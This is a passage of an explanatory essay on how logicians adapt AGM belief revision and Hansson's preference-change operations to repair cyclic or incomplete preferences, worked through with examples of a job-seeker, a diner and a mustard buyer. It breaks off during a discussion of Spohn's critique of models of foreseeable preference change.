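# Repairing Inconsistent Preferences by the Smallest Change

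## Inconsistent preferences and the belief revision model

Decision theory and the logic of preference describe what an agent values through comparisons, in which the agent prefers one option to another or finds the two equally good. Comparisons that each look reasonable can still fail to fit together, because they run in a circle or leave some pairs of options uncompared. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how to restore consistency to a set of beliefs while giving up as little as possible, and since the 1990s some of them have applied its methods to preferences. How far the analogy holds is an open question. An agent with inconsistent preferences may be able to repair them with a small change, or she may have to replace them with something simpler.

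Most of the vocabulary is standard and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A strict preference, written A ≻ B, means that the agent ranks A above B, and it rules out B ≻ A. Indifference means that she judges the two equally good. A gap is a pair of options that she neither ranks nor judges equally good. Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps. They are transitive when, if she holds A ≻ B and B ≻ C, she always holds A ≻ C too. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, and preferences without cycles are acyclic. Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity, because someone who holds A ≻ B and B ≻ C but has never compared A with C violates transitivity without having a cycle.

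Suppose a job-seeker has three offers, A, B and C, and cares about pay, interest and closeness to home.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Closeness to home | C | A | B |

In each pair, she prefers the job that wins on two of the three criteria. A beats B on pay and closeness, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and closeness, so she holds A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Each criterion ranks the jobs consistently, and the cycle comes from the rule that combines them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, cites a 1954 example by May with the same structure, and points out that majority voting can produce such a cycle too, with groups of voters in place of criteria. The rule presupposes that the criteria count equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this is why people commonly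 use it to combine the wishes of different persons rather than the different aspects of one person's decision. The job-seeker also has a fourth offer, D, which is so unlike the others that she cannot compare it with any of them, so her preferences have three gaps as well as the cycle.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, told the original story about three academic posts, where each step down in rank brought $500 more in salary. In the present example, she holds job A and would pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. She would then have the job she started with and less money. Davidson and colleagues also objected more simply that whichever job she accepts, she prefers another, so her preferences leave her no rational choice.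 The pump assumes chiefly that she can trade jobs against money and that some payment, however small, is always worth making for a preferred job. Gustafsson grants that an agent who foresees all the offers can avoid the standard version, but he constructs others meant to exploit her too. Gaps in preferences are more disputed. Gustafsson argues that rationality forbids them as well, while Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it even makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*.

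### Changing beliefs with as little loss as possible

The theory that might help with such preferences began as a theory of beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. AGM and its offshoots are still the core of the study of belief revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, so the theory grew partly out of thinking about norms.

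AGM represents what an agent believes by a set of sentences. In the original version this is a belief set, which is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its sentences. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so Isaac Levi suggested reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing. A belief base is smaller and contains only the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right. She derives the rest from them.

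Two people can agree in all their beliefs and still have different bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these two beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

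There are three basic operations on a belief set K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p with its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p, together with enough of whatever implies it that p does not simply follow again.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever must go for the result to be consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first gives up the denial of p and then adds p. In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) rank three aims of revision. The first is to accept the new information, the second is to avoid contradiction unless the new information is itself contradictory, and the third is to keep earlier beliefs unless one of the first two aims requires giving them up.

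Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, describes a database containing four sentences: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. To revise, the agent must first contract by "the bird is white". Dropping any one of the four sentences is enough for that, and logic alone does not determine which one to drop.

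AGM makes the choice using remainders, the largest subsets of the original set that no longer imply the unwanted sentence. If the four sentences are the base, there are four remainders, each missing one sentence. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the sentences they have in common. She therefore loses one sentence for each remainder picked, and keeps nothing if all four are picked.

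The best revision depends on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. Gärdenfors turned to a ranking because it proved difficult to define precisely how much information a revision loses. Suppose the agent is certain that Sweden is in Europe, the bird is plainly a swan, and the generalisation that European swans are white has explained many sightings, but the belief that the bird came from Sweden rests on a smudged label. The agent then gives up the belief about the bird's origin, adds that the bird is not white, and can now infer that it did not come from Sweden.

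Even for beliefs, logicians disagree about what it means to lose as little as possible. AGM captures the idea with a postulate called Recovery, under which an agent who gives up p and later takes it back regains everything she lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample. A reader reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. If a reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra had a child, she has no reason to believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. Recovery fails for contraction on a belief base, which many would count in favour of bases.

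### Repair as consolidation

Unlike the swan case, the job-seeker's case involves no new information. Her three preferences already conflict, and none of them takes priority the way a new observation does in revision. The highest-ranking aim in revision, accepting the new information, therefore does not apply, and only consistency and minimal change remain. Consolidation fits this case because it makes an inconsistent set consistent by removing elements, with no new input. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced it in 1991 and later worked out separate operations for changing preferences. The consolidation of a base X is written X ÷ ⊥, meaning that the agent contracts X by a contradiction so that what remains no longer implies one.

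This recipe works for bases but not for belief sets. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, and information about how the contradiction arose is lost. The job example shows the same loss on a smaller scale. If the job-seeker adds everything that transitivity yields from her cycle, each of A, B and C ends up above each of the others. The opposite cycle, A ≻ C, C ≻ B, B ≻ A, yields the same result, so she can't recover her three original preferences from the closed set. A repair therefore has to start from those preferences, without their consequences.

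With those three preferences as the base and the standard of coherence fixed, there are three remainders, each of which keeps two preferences. If the standard is transitivity, each remainder also settles the third pair.

| Preference dropped | Preferences kept | Resulting ranking | Criterion with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B, B ≻ C | A, B, C | Pay |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C, C ≻ A | B, C, A | Interest |
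| B ≻ C | C ≻ A, A ≻ B | C, A, B | Closeness to home |

If the standard is acyclicity alone, she can drop C ≻ A and stop there, which leaves a new gap between A and C. If it is transitivity, she must also accept A ≻ C, the reverse of what she held before. D is unaffected either way. Consolidation only removes things, so it can create gaps but not fill them.

What AGM calls minimal change also need not be the smallest change. An agent may select all three remainders and keep only what they share, which is nothing, and this still counts as an AGM-style contraction. Relevance, the postulate that limits unnecessary removals from bases, only rules out removing elements that play no part in the conflict. Under it, the job-seeker could not discard an unrelated preference for tea over coffee, but she could discard the entire cycle. Finding a smallest repair therefore requires adding a measure of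 size to AGM.

One also has to say which preferences matter more. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) considers adding a preference for 4 over 1 to a ranking of four options, 1, 2, 3, 4. The addition creates a cycle, so at least one of the original comparisons has to go, and the choice has to reflect an implicit order over the comparisons. This order is again an entrenchment ranking, here applied to preferences. But the standard postulates for entrenchment of beliefs imply that the entrenchment ranking is transitive and complete. If the same postulates govern preferences, an agent with a cycle and three gaps in her ranking of jobs can use this method only if her ranking of those preferences is transitive and complete.

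### A small edit or one overriding goal

The job-seeker could avoid all of these problems by deciding that only pay counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes this type of solution as reduction to a single dimension, as when cost-benefit analysts convert every consideration into money or utilitarians convert it into units of utility. Ranking the jobs by pay removes the cycle and also fills the gaps, since D has a salary like any other job.

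Ranking by pay alone gives her the same order for A, B and C as dropping C ≻ A. But after that small edit, she still cares about interest and closeness to home, still cannot place D, and will judge the next offer by all three criteria. After the switch to pay, she would take dull work on another continent for a slightly higher salary. A defender of the switch can fairly answer that the small edit only postpones the trouble, because the two-out-of-three rule that produced the cycle is still in place and will produce more cycles. The small edit therefore needs a defence.

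Can an agent remove the faults in her preferences by a small edit that she endorses, or must she adopt one goal that overrides the rest? The answer depends partly on whether "smallest" is well defined. If size is the number of preferences dropped, three repairs tie for smallest in the jobs example. If a reversal counts for more than a deletion, the acyclic repair that leaves A and C unranked is smaller than the transitive one that reverses their order. Someone might instead count changes to the criteria or the rule, and let the pairwise preferences follow from those.

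Even if she has agreed on a measure, her current values may still not select one of the tied repairs. Each of her three preferences is supported by two criteria and opposed by one, so by her own rule they are equally well supported. If she tosses a coin, the edit will be small, but it won't be one that her values favour. If she finds on reflection that pay matters most to her, C ≻ A is the natural preference to give up, because it is the only one of the three that goes against pay. But then she has selected the repair through reflection, and it remains open whether she uncovered a priority she already had or created a new one.

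After the first repair, new offers arrive and new cycles form. The original AGM model covers only changes to one given set of beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a severe limitation, and logicians differ widely over the rules for repeated change. The order of her repairs might affect her final ranking. If each repair favours pay a little more than the last, a long series of small edits could lead her to the same single-minded ranking she declined to adopt in one step.

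## Hansson's operations for changing preferences

Sven Ove Hansson first published his framework for changing preferences in 1995 and reworked it for his book *The Structure of Values and Norms*. Hansson (2001) calls models of this kind input-assimilating, meaning that a function takes the agent's current state and an input to a new state. Such models suit systems that change only when something outside acts on them, such as databases, and Hansson thinks they also suit human minds tolerably well. But someone who notices a cycle in her own preferences has received no input. Repair is therefore not one of the changes Hansson built the framework for, although most of its parts can be reused.

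### Preference states as sets of relations

The basic object is a preference relation, a set of ordered pairs in which ⟨A, B⟩ means "A is at least as good as B". If the relation contains ⟨A, B⟩ but not ⟨B, A⟩, the agent strictly prefers A to B. If it contains both pairs, she is indifferent, and if it contains neither, she has a preference gap. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C is the set {⟨A, B⟩, ⟨B, C⟩, ⟨A, C⟩}, leaving out the trivial pairs that compare an option with itself.

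A relation validates a sentence when the sentence is true of it. Every sentence about the options is either true or false of a given relation, so a single relation cannot represent some states of mind. In *Preference States*, a chapter of the book, Hansson (2001) gives the example of someone who holds that at least one of A and B is better than C, without holding that A is better or that B is. Any relation that validates "A is better than C or B is better than C" must contain one of those two preferences, so it includes a preference she does not hold.

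Hansson therefore uses a preference model, which is a set of relations. A sentence holds in the model if every relation in the set validates it. For the person just described, two relations are enough, {⟨A, C⟩} and {⟨B, C⟩}. They disagree about A ≻ C and about B ≻ C, but "A ≻ C or B ≻ C" is true of both. (This works only if she hasn't ranked A and B. If she also held A ≻ B, transitivity would turn B ≻ C into A ≻ C, and she would be committed to A ≻ C either way.)

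Preference models also distinguish two ways of lacking a preference. If no relation in the model ranks A against B, the agent holds that they are not comparable. If some relations rank A above B and the others rank B above A, she holds that they are comparable but has no view on which is better. Hansson intends the model to describe her state of mind itself, so he does not mean the second state as ignorance of her own preferences, though he allows that reading.

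The modeller then chooses a standard of coherence, such as transitivity or acyclicity. The sentences that hold in the model must be consistent with this standard and include everything it implies. Hansson's own minimum standard for preferences that guide choice includes neither completeness nor full transitivity.

### The four operations

Hansson recognises four kinds of input. In revision by A ≻ B, the agent acquires that preference. In contraction by A ≻ B, she stops holding it but need not adopt B ≻ A. Addition brings a new option under consideration, and subtraction removes an old one. Hansson treats other inputs as sequences of these four. *Contracting preference relations for database applications* (2009) notes that he handles a change by several sentences at once as a change by their conjunction.

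| Operation | Main requirements | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by p | p holds afterwards, the result is coherent, and it stays as similar as possible to the old state | Ignoring the input, tolerating a new cycle, reshuffling options without need |
| Contraction by p | p no longer holds, and no new sentence comes to hold | Keeping other preferences that still imply p, or using the occasion to adopt new ones |
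| Subtraction of X | Comparisons among the remaining options stay as they were | Re-ranking A and B because X has gone |
| Addition of X | Old comparisons stay until the agent places X in a way that conflicts with them | Re-ranking A and B merely because X has turned up |

Subtracting an option X is easy, because deleting every pair that contains X cannot create a cycle or break transitivity, so nothing else has to change. Adding an option X is harder, because the agent may not know where to rank it. A preference model can represent this uncertainty by including every coherent relation that agrees with an old relation on the old options and also ranks X.

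Contraction is more controversial. Hansson defines it in terms of revision, so it satisfies Recovery, the postulate challenged by the Cleopatra example. Suppose an agent with the transitive ranking A ≻ B ≻ C gives up A ≻ C. She must also give up A ≻ B or B ≻ C, since together they imply A ≻ C. Suppose she gives up B ≻ C and keeps A ≻ B. If she later readopts A ≻ C, she has no reason to regain B ≻ C, so Recovery looks wrong.

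It holds in Hansson's framework because the model can keep a trace of the old ranking. The Harper identity, the usual way to define contraction in terms of revision, pools the old relations with those that a revision by the denial of A ≻ C would produce. Here the pool consists of the full ranking, {⟨A, B⟩} and {⟨B, C⟩}. None of her three preferences is true of every relation in the pool, so she has lost all three. But the full ranking is the only relation in the pool with A ≻ C, so when she readopts A ≻ C, the other two preferences return as well. This follows logically from the model, but it is doubtful that someone who has really dropped B ≻ C would regain it just by readopting A ≻ C.

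Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, represent the agent by a single set of preferences, which carries no such trace. In place of Recovery, they require that an agent who gives up a strict preference lose exactly one more preference for each option ranked between the two. In their example, Alice prefers apples to both oranges and pears, and prefers oranges and pears to bananas. Then she learns that bananas are far healthier than apples. To stop preferring apples to bananas, she must also give up one preference in the chain through oranges and one in the chain through pears, so she loses three in total. She could, for instance, give up her preferences for apples over each of the other fruits.

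Some changes do not fit any of the four operations. For example, the job-seeker's friends might persuade her that a cycle or two in her preferences does no harm. That would change her standard of coherence, which a new preference or a new option cannot represent.

### Similarity and the priority index

For revision, the agent needs to know which coherent relations are closest to the ones she started with. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, sets out Hansson's rule. It uses the symmetric difference of two relations, which consists of the pairs that are in one of them but not in the other. If the symmetric difference between the old relation and one candidate is a proper part of the difference for another candidate, the candidate with fewer changes must count as closer. Counting the pairs is the simplest measure that does this. On that count, deleting a strict preference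 costs one, and reversing it costs two, because one pair goes and another comes in. (Other measures are possible and give different answers.)

Ties are common, and Hansson breaks some of them with a priority index, which is a set of options that comes from outside the preference state. The rule first compares candidates only on pairs of options outside the index. If they tie on those pairs, it compares them on all pairs. The rule therefore changes comparisons between options outside the index as little as possible, and moves the options in the index instead.

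Grüne-Yanoff gives conflicting descriptions of the index. The index is said to contain the preferences that the agent should change last, but the same passage gives priority to preferences between options outside it. Grüne-Yanoff's verbal statement of the comparison rule supports the second description, so an option goes into the index if the agent is ready to loosen its place in the ranking.

### One revision worked through

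In Grüne-Yanoff's restaurant example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, so A ≻ B ≻ C. After sampling the menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Replacing A ≻ C with C ≻ A would create a cycle, so at least one other preference has to change too. Three complete rankings contain the new preference.

| New ranking | Old preferences reversed | Pairs changed |
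|---|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ B and A ≻ C | 4 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | B ≻ C and A ≻ C | 4 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | All three | 6 |

The complete reversal is ruled out because it changes more than necessary. The other two rankings tie. In B ≻ C ≻ A, the Afghan restaurant moves to the bottom, and in C ≻ A ≻ B, the Chinese one moves to the top.

The index can determine which of them is chosen. If it contains only A, the rule first compares them on B and C, the one pair that does not involve A. B ≻ C ≻ A wins because it keeps the old order of that pair. If the index contains only C, C ≻ A ≻ B wins because it keeps A ≻ B. An index containing only B does not separate the two rankings, since they agree about A and C. The direction of the index matters, because if putting A in the index protected A's comparisons, an index containing only A would select C ≻ A ≻ B instead.

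Without a useful index, both rankings stay in the revised model. The diner then holds C ≻ A, and she also holds that the Bangladeshi restaurant is either the best or the worst of the three. Exactly one of her two old preferences about it has survived, but it isn't settled which. Hansson needed sets of relations to represent this kind of state. Such a state is less useful to someone who needs a single ranking, such as a database designer sorting search results, and *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* objects that Hansson's 1995 paper does not address how to construct revised relations.

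Grüne-Yanoff's table of results assumes that the new ranking is complete. If the diner's ranking may have gaps, she can also change only four pairs by dropping all three old preferences, adding C ≻ A, and leaving B unranked. Once the model includes that relation, she no longer holds even that B is best or worst.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also make them easier to revise. Grüne-Yanoff compares two agents, who here can be diners ranking restaurants. Both prefer A to B and B to C, but only one has compared A with C, and she prefers A. Both now come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The diner who never compared A with C just reverses one preference each time and ends with C ≻ B and B ≻ A. For the diner who holds A ≻ C, the second change creates a cycle, so she has to give up either C ≻ B or A ≻ C. Either choice changes the same number of pairs, so counting pairs doesn't settle which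 to give up. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the better model represents the gap explicitly and requires only acyclicity, since an agent should not have to sacrifice anything for a preference she doesn't hold. That seems right. It also means that filling in every consequence of transitivity before revising can create conflicts that the agent never had.

Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that the priority index cannot express a condition of the form "if this preference changes, that one must change too". Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve very similar food. If the diner now prefers Chinese to Afghan, she probably has reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi as well. The sensible ranking is then C ≻ B ≻ A, even though it changes the most.

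### From revision to repair

Hansson's framework does not apply directly to the job-seeker's preferences, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, because a preference model must already be coherent. She could use the framework if she treated one of her preferences as new. If she starts with A ≻ B and B ≻ C and then revises by C ≻ A, the result will be coherent. But C ≻ A is then certain to survive, only because she chose to treat it as the new one.

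Consolidation treats the three preferences alike. Hansson devised it for beliefs, and the chapter on preference change in his book has sections on revision, contraction, subtraction and addition, but none on consolidation. Using it on a cycle of preferences therefore modestly extends his framework. Alechina and colleagues do something similar for an agent who acquires several preferences at once. They combine the old and new preferences and remove enough of them that no contradiction follows, and they credit the method to Hansson.

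Under acyclicity, the job-seeker's maximal acyclic subsets are the three remainders from before, each missing one of her preferences. If she has no reason to favour any of them, the AGM recipe leaves her with none of the three preferences. A further extension preserves more of her view by treating the three subsets as relations and combining them in one preference model. None of her three preferences holds in this model either, but she still holds that A ≻ B or B ≻ C, and likewise for the other two pairs of her preferences, because each subset gives up only one preference. She also holds that B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C are all false. An agent who began with the opposite cycle would end up with a different model, so the direction of the cycle survives, which it did not when the job-seeker added all the consequences of transitivity to her preferences.

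She still doesn't know which job to take. If she drops C ≻ A, then A is the only job that no other job beats. If she drops A ≻ B, it is B, and if she drops B ≻ C, it is C. Her preferences are now coherent even though they don't settle her choice, and that is real progress for a theory of repair.

Hansson's priority index cannot determine which preference to drop either. Suppose the job-seeker puts A in the index. The rule then protects B ≻ C, her only preference that does not involve A. That eliminates one repair, but dropping A ≻ B and dropping C ≻ A still tie. Indexing only B or only C also leaves two repairs tied. If she indexes two or three of the jobs, no preference has both its options outside the index, so all three repairs tie. A single indexed option was enough for the diner because her new preference had already fixed the order of A and C, whereas no preference in the job-seeker's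 cycle is fixed. She could instead index preferences rather than options and mark C ≻ A as the one to loosen. That would select a repair, but only because she had already decided which preference to drop, and she would need a separate reason for that decision.

If she insists on transitivity, more relations tie for closest. No transitive relation is one pair away from her cycle, but six are two pairs away. Three of them reverse one preference, which gives the rankings by pay, by interest and by closeness to home. The other three delete two preferences and keep one. Judging all three jobs equally good is only one pair further away, since it adds three pairs and deletes none.

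Subtraction can remove the cycle without any of this. If the firm behind C withdraws its offer, deleting every pair that contains C leaves A ≻ B, which is coherent. The job-seeker has not changed her mind about anything, so this is hardly a repair. If the firm renews its offer and she compares C with A and B as before, the cycle comes back.

### A variant for partial information and unforeseen options

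In Hansson's framework, preferences compare complete alternatives, such as one whole job with another. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) argues that agents often know only part of their own preferences and discover options they had never thought of. Its model uses CP-nets, networks of conditional preferences. Each feature of an outcome has a table giving the agent's preference about it, which may depend on other features. For example, a traveller might prefer a stopover on daytime flights but a direct flight at night. The model allows these tables to be incomplete.

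In one of their examples, a woman who prefers fish to soup eats a delicious soup and discovers that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. From then on she prefers soup when turmeric is available. In Hansson's terms this would be an addition followed by revisions. In the network, turmeric becomes a new feature that her choice of meal depends on, and her old preference for fish now applies only to meals without turmeric. They treat a smoker the same way. She decides that a peaceful life, free of friends who nag her, matters more to her than cigarettes. She then prefers not to smoke if she can have that peace, but keeps her old preference for smoking in case she can't.

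The network also provides something like entrenchment. If the agent's preference about one feature depends on another feature, she gives up the dependent preference more readily. Cadilhac and colleagues present this as an advantage over Hansson's model, which needs such guidance from outside. The agent still tries first to change as few preferences as possible, and uses the dependencies only to break ties.

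The revision operation satisfies versions of several AGM postulates. The result always includes the new preference, and it is consistent if the new preference is. If the new preference doesn't conflict with the existing ones, nothing else changes. The result is not required to contain all its own consequences, because the operation is meant to model incomplete information.

The dependencies do not help with a plain ranking, however. Cadilhac and colleagues revise a ≻ b ≻ c by c ≻ a, the same problem as the diner's, and find two equally small changes. One keeps a ≻ b and reverses b ≻ c, and the other keeps b ≻ c and reverses a ≻ b. All the preferences concern a single feature, so none depends on another and dependencies cannot break the tie. Their rule then keeps only what the two results share and adds the new preference, which leaves c ≻ a and nothing about b. Hansson's framework, restricted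 to complete rankings, would at least have preserved the judgement that b is either best or worst. The job-seeker's three preferences do not depend on one another either when she compares jobs as wholes. A network could rank them only if she first broke the jobs down into features and worked out which preferences depend on which.

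## How revising preferences differs from revising beliefs

When the agent in the swan example gives up her belief that the bird came from Sweden, she may be wrong, and she can find out. If the trapper's logbook turns up and records that the bird was caught in Sweden, she will see that she dropped the wrong belief. She can then restore it and give up the generalisation that all European swans are white.

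The job-seeker has no equivalent of the logbook. If she breaks her cycle by dropping C ≻ A, it is hard to think of anything she could discover later that would show she should have dropped B ≻ C instead.

### Whether anything can correct a preference

On a view that goes back to David Hume, there are very few grounds for criticizing a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, Humeans allow the criticism that a person's preferences are inconsistent, or that she used a false belief to derive one preference from others. The first criticism applies to the job-seeker's three preferences jointly, but it doesn't identify which one is at fault.

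Some critics of Hume hold that some or all preferences are a kind of belief. For a realist who holds this view, C ≻ A is the belief that job C is better than job A. If "better than" is transitive, at least one of the job-seeker's three beliefs is false, and a repair that drops a true one is a mistake, as it would be in the swan example. Humeans answer that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is defective if it doesn't match the world, but a desire isn't, because its role is to move us to make the world match it. Some Humeans, including David Lewis, also argue that treating desires as beliefs is incompatible with Bayesian decision theory.

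Even if the realist is right that one job is really better, the job-seeker needs evidence about which one it is, and it is unclear what would count as evidence. Suppose she takes job A and after a year finds it dull. A realist can treat this as evidence that A was never the better job. A subjectivist, who thinks that preferences can be judged only by the person's own attitudes, will conclude either that she has learned a fact about the work or that her tastes have changed, in which case her old preference was not a mistake.

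The subjectivist has a partial substitute, because people have preferences about their own preferences. An addict may prefer not to prefer smoking. If the job-seeker would like to be someone who cares more about interesting work, that counts against A ≻ B, the only one of her three preferences that ranks a less interesting job above a more interesting one. But these second-order preferences can conflict too, and no later discovery corrects them either.

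It is also unclear whether she can change her preferences just by deciding to. The encyclopedia entry recounts Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories his firm sells. When the firm lays him off and offers him a car with all of them, he remembers how he came to want them and so chooses not to act on the preference. The job-seeker may likewise choose not to act on A ≻ C if she adopts it only to make her ranking transitive. Dropping C ≻ A without replacing it is safer because she doesn't have to acquire a new preference, though she may still lean towards C.

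### Preference changes that begin with beliefs

Many preferences depend on beliefs, which evidence can correct. In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre start with someone who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. Their model ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility and, separately, by preference. New information changes only the plausibility ranking.

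| State | Preference | Plausibility before | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, fish fresh | Best | High | Low |
| Doesn't eat, fish fresh | Middle | High | Low |
| Doesn't eat, fish old | Middle | Low | High |
| Eats, fish old | Worst | Low | High |

She prefers to eat if she ranks the most plausible states in which she eats above the most plausible states in which she doesn't. Before the news, the most plausible states are the two with fresh fish, so she prefers to eat. Afterwards, they are the two with old fish, so she prefers not to. If several states tie as most plausible, the model allows three ways to compare the groups: requiring every state in one to rank above every state in the other, comparing their best states, or comparing their worst.

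Lang and van der Torre then ask which AGM-style postulates these changes satisfy. One candidate postulate is that a person who wants something to be true still prefers it after learning that it is true. This holds if the revision keeps the old plausibility order among the states where it is true and among those where it is false. The requirement is debatable, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* points out that in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, someone who has become wealthy may no longer desire to become wealthy.

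Another candidate principle is that only surprising news changes preferences. The corresponding principle for beliefs is a basic part of AGM, where an agent who learns something she didn't disbelieve keeps all her old beliefs. The principle can fail for preferences. An abstract counterexample from Lang and van der Torre fits a student who expects to study and pass, and who thinks she would fail if she didn't study. Her ranking, from best to worst, is passing without studying, studying and passing, failing without studying, and studying and failing. She prefers to study because she ranks studying and passing above failing without studying. A reliable source then tells her that she will pass, which she already expected. If she now treats every state in which she passes as more plausible than every state in which she fails, she compares studying and passing with passing without studying. She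 then prefers not to study, so her preference has reversed even though she hasn't had to give up any belief.

New facts could also remove the job-seeker's cycle. C beats A on interest and closeness to home. If she checks a map and finds that C's office is farther away than A's, then A beats C on pay and closeness, and her two-out-of-three rule gives the ranking A, B, C. Her criteria and rule stay the same, and she can return to her earlier ranking of A and C if the map is wrong. It therefore makes sense for her to check her facts before changing any preference. The sushi model can't help with cycles because it assumes that the preference ranking of states is transitive and complete.

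Grüne-Yanoff calls a preference change pure when no change in belief drives it. Richard Bradley's Bayesian model handles both pure and belief-driven changes. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and incomes, can explain even addiction and fashion. If all apparent changes of taste could be explained this way, facts could in principle correct them all, and revising preferences would be much more like revising beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives reasons to doubt this, partly because models of belief-driven change are quite restrictive. Jeffrey's, for example, has to keep the values of complete possible worlds fixed. The entry adds that people's favourite activities change as they grow up, and that it would be strange to attribute this entirely to new beliefs about those activities.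 In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) likewise object that the standard theory cannot account for changes that come from experience or psychological change instead of information. Pure changes therefore seem real, although which changes count as pure depends somewhat on how the modeller describes the options. Lang and van der Torre note that if the language can describe eating but not freshness, the sushi-eater's ranking of states does change.

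### Why a new preference needs extra information

The input to AGM belief revision is a sentence, whereas the primary input to a pure preference change is usually non-linguistic, such as an experience or a change in the body. For example, people don't grow tired of a mustard by accepting a sentence about it. A sentence such as "C is better than A" is a secondary input that records one effect of what happened, and quite different events can produce the same sentence.

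The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a version of the diner's problem in which someone ranks three brands of mustard A ≻ B ≻ C and then comes to prefer C to A. If she has grown tired of A, her new ranking should be B ≻ C ≻ A. If she has come to like C more, it should be C ≻ A ≻ B. If both have happened, the complete reversal may describe her best, although minimizing the number of changed pairs rules it out. The new preference is C ≻ A in all three cases, so no method that uses only the old ranking and the new preference can get all of them right. The entry's solution is to add information to the input, such as which brand moves while the others keep their order.

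Beliefs raise a milder form of the problem, since evidence also reaches people through experience. But in the swan case, most of the information needed for choosing which belief to give up was available before the bird turned out to be black, because the label was already smudged. In the mustard case, the event that creates the new preference also determines which old preferences become easier to give up, and the next event may do the same to others.

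This is a difficulty for repair, because noticing a cycle provides no such information. The job-seeker could look back at how she acquired each preference. Perhaps C ≻ A dates from a week of cancelled trains, when living near work seemed unusually important. That could be a reason to loosen the preference, but only if she thinks the week distorted her judgement. If she thinks the week taught her what commuting is like, it is a reason to keep C ≻ A.

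### What a withdrawn preference leaves behind

Someone who gives up her belief that p usually just ends up with no view about p, typically because her evidence doesn't settle it. A gap in preference may instead be a settled attitude, which no further information would change. So if the job-seeker drops C ≻ A without replacing it, she may have only withdrawn her old preference and become undecided between A and C. But if she now holds that they cannot be compared, she has made a new judgement and needs grounds for it.

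The formal definitions that Grüne-Yanoff takes from Hansson contain the same difference. A belief set can leave out both p and its negation, but deleting C ≻ A from a single preference relation makes "C is not better than A" true of that relation. Only Hansson's preference models can leave open whether C is better than A, as a belief set can for p.

The Recovery postulate is no more reliable for preferences than for beliefs. Suppose the mustard-eater with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C reads that the factory that makes A has a contamination problem, and stops preferring A to B or C. When the newspaper retracts the story, she regains both preferences, as Recovery requires. Now suppose she loses the same two preferences because she has eaten too much of A. Months later she tires of C too, and prefers A to C again. Recovery requires that she also prefer A to B again, but tiring of C gives her no reason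 to.

She loses the same preferences and readopts the same one in both versions, so no postulate that mentions only the preferences can give the right result in both. The right result depends on whether she regains her original grounds. The same problem arose in the Cleopatra example, where the reliable source supported only part of what the reader had believed because of the novel.

### Changes the agent can foresee

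In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn criticizes the models economists use for planning when a person expects her preferences to change. These models represent the future as a tree in which each decision point has its own options, probabilities and utilities, and a decision rule can use only that information. Spohn argues that no such rule can be adequate, because two situations can fit the same tree and still require different choices.

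One of his pairs involves beliefs. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease and can take a test, which has a 25% chance of showing that he has the disease, a 25% chance of showing that he doesn't, and a 50% chance of showing nothing. A traveller knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11. Unless he writes both times down, he has a 25% chance of forgetting the 11 and becoming convinced of the 8, and a 25% chance of the reverse. Obviously the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times, so the patient should welcome a change in his beliefs and the traveller should prevent one.

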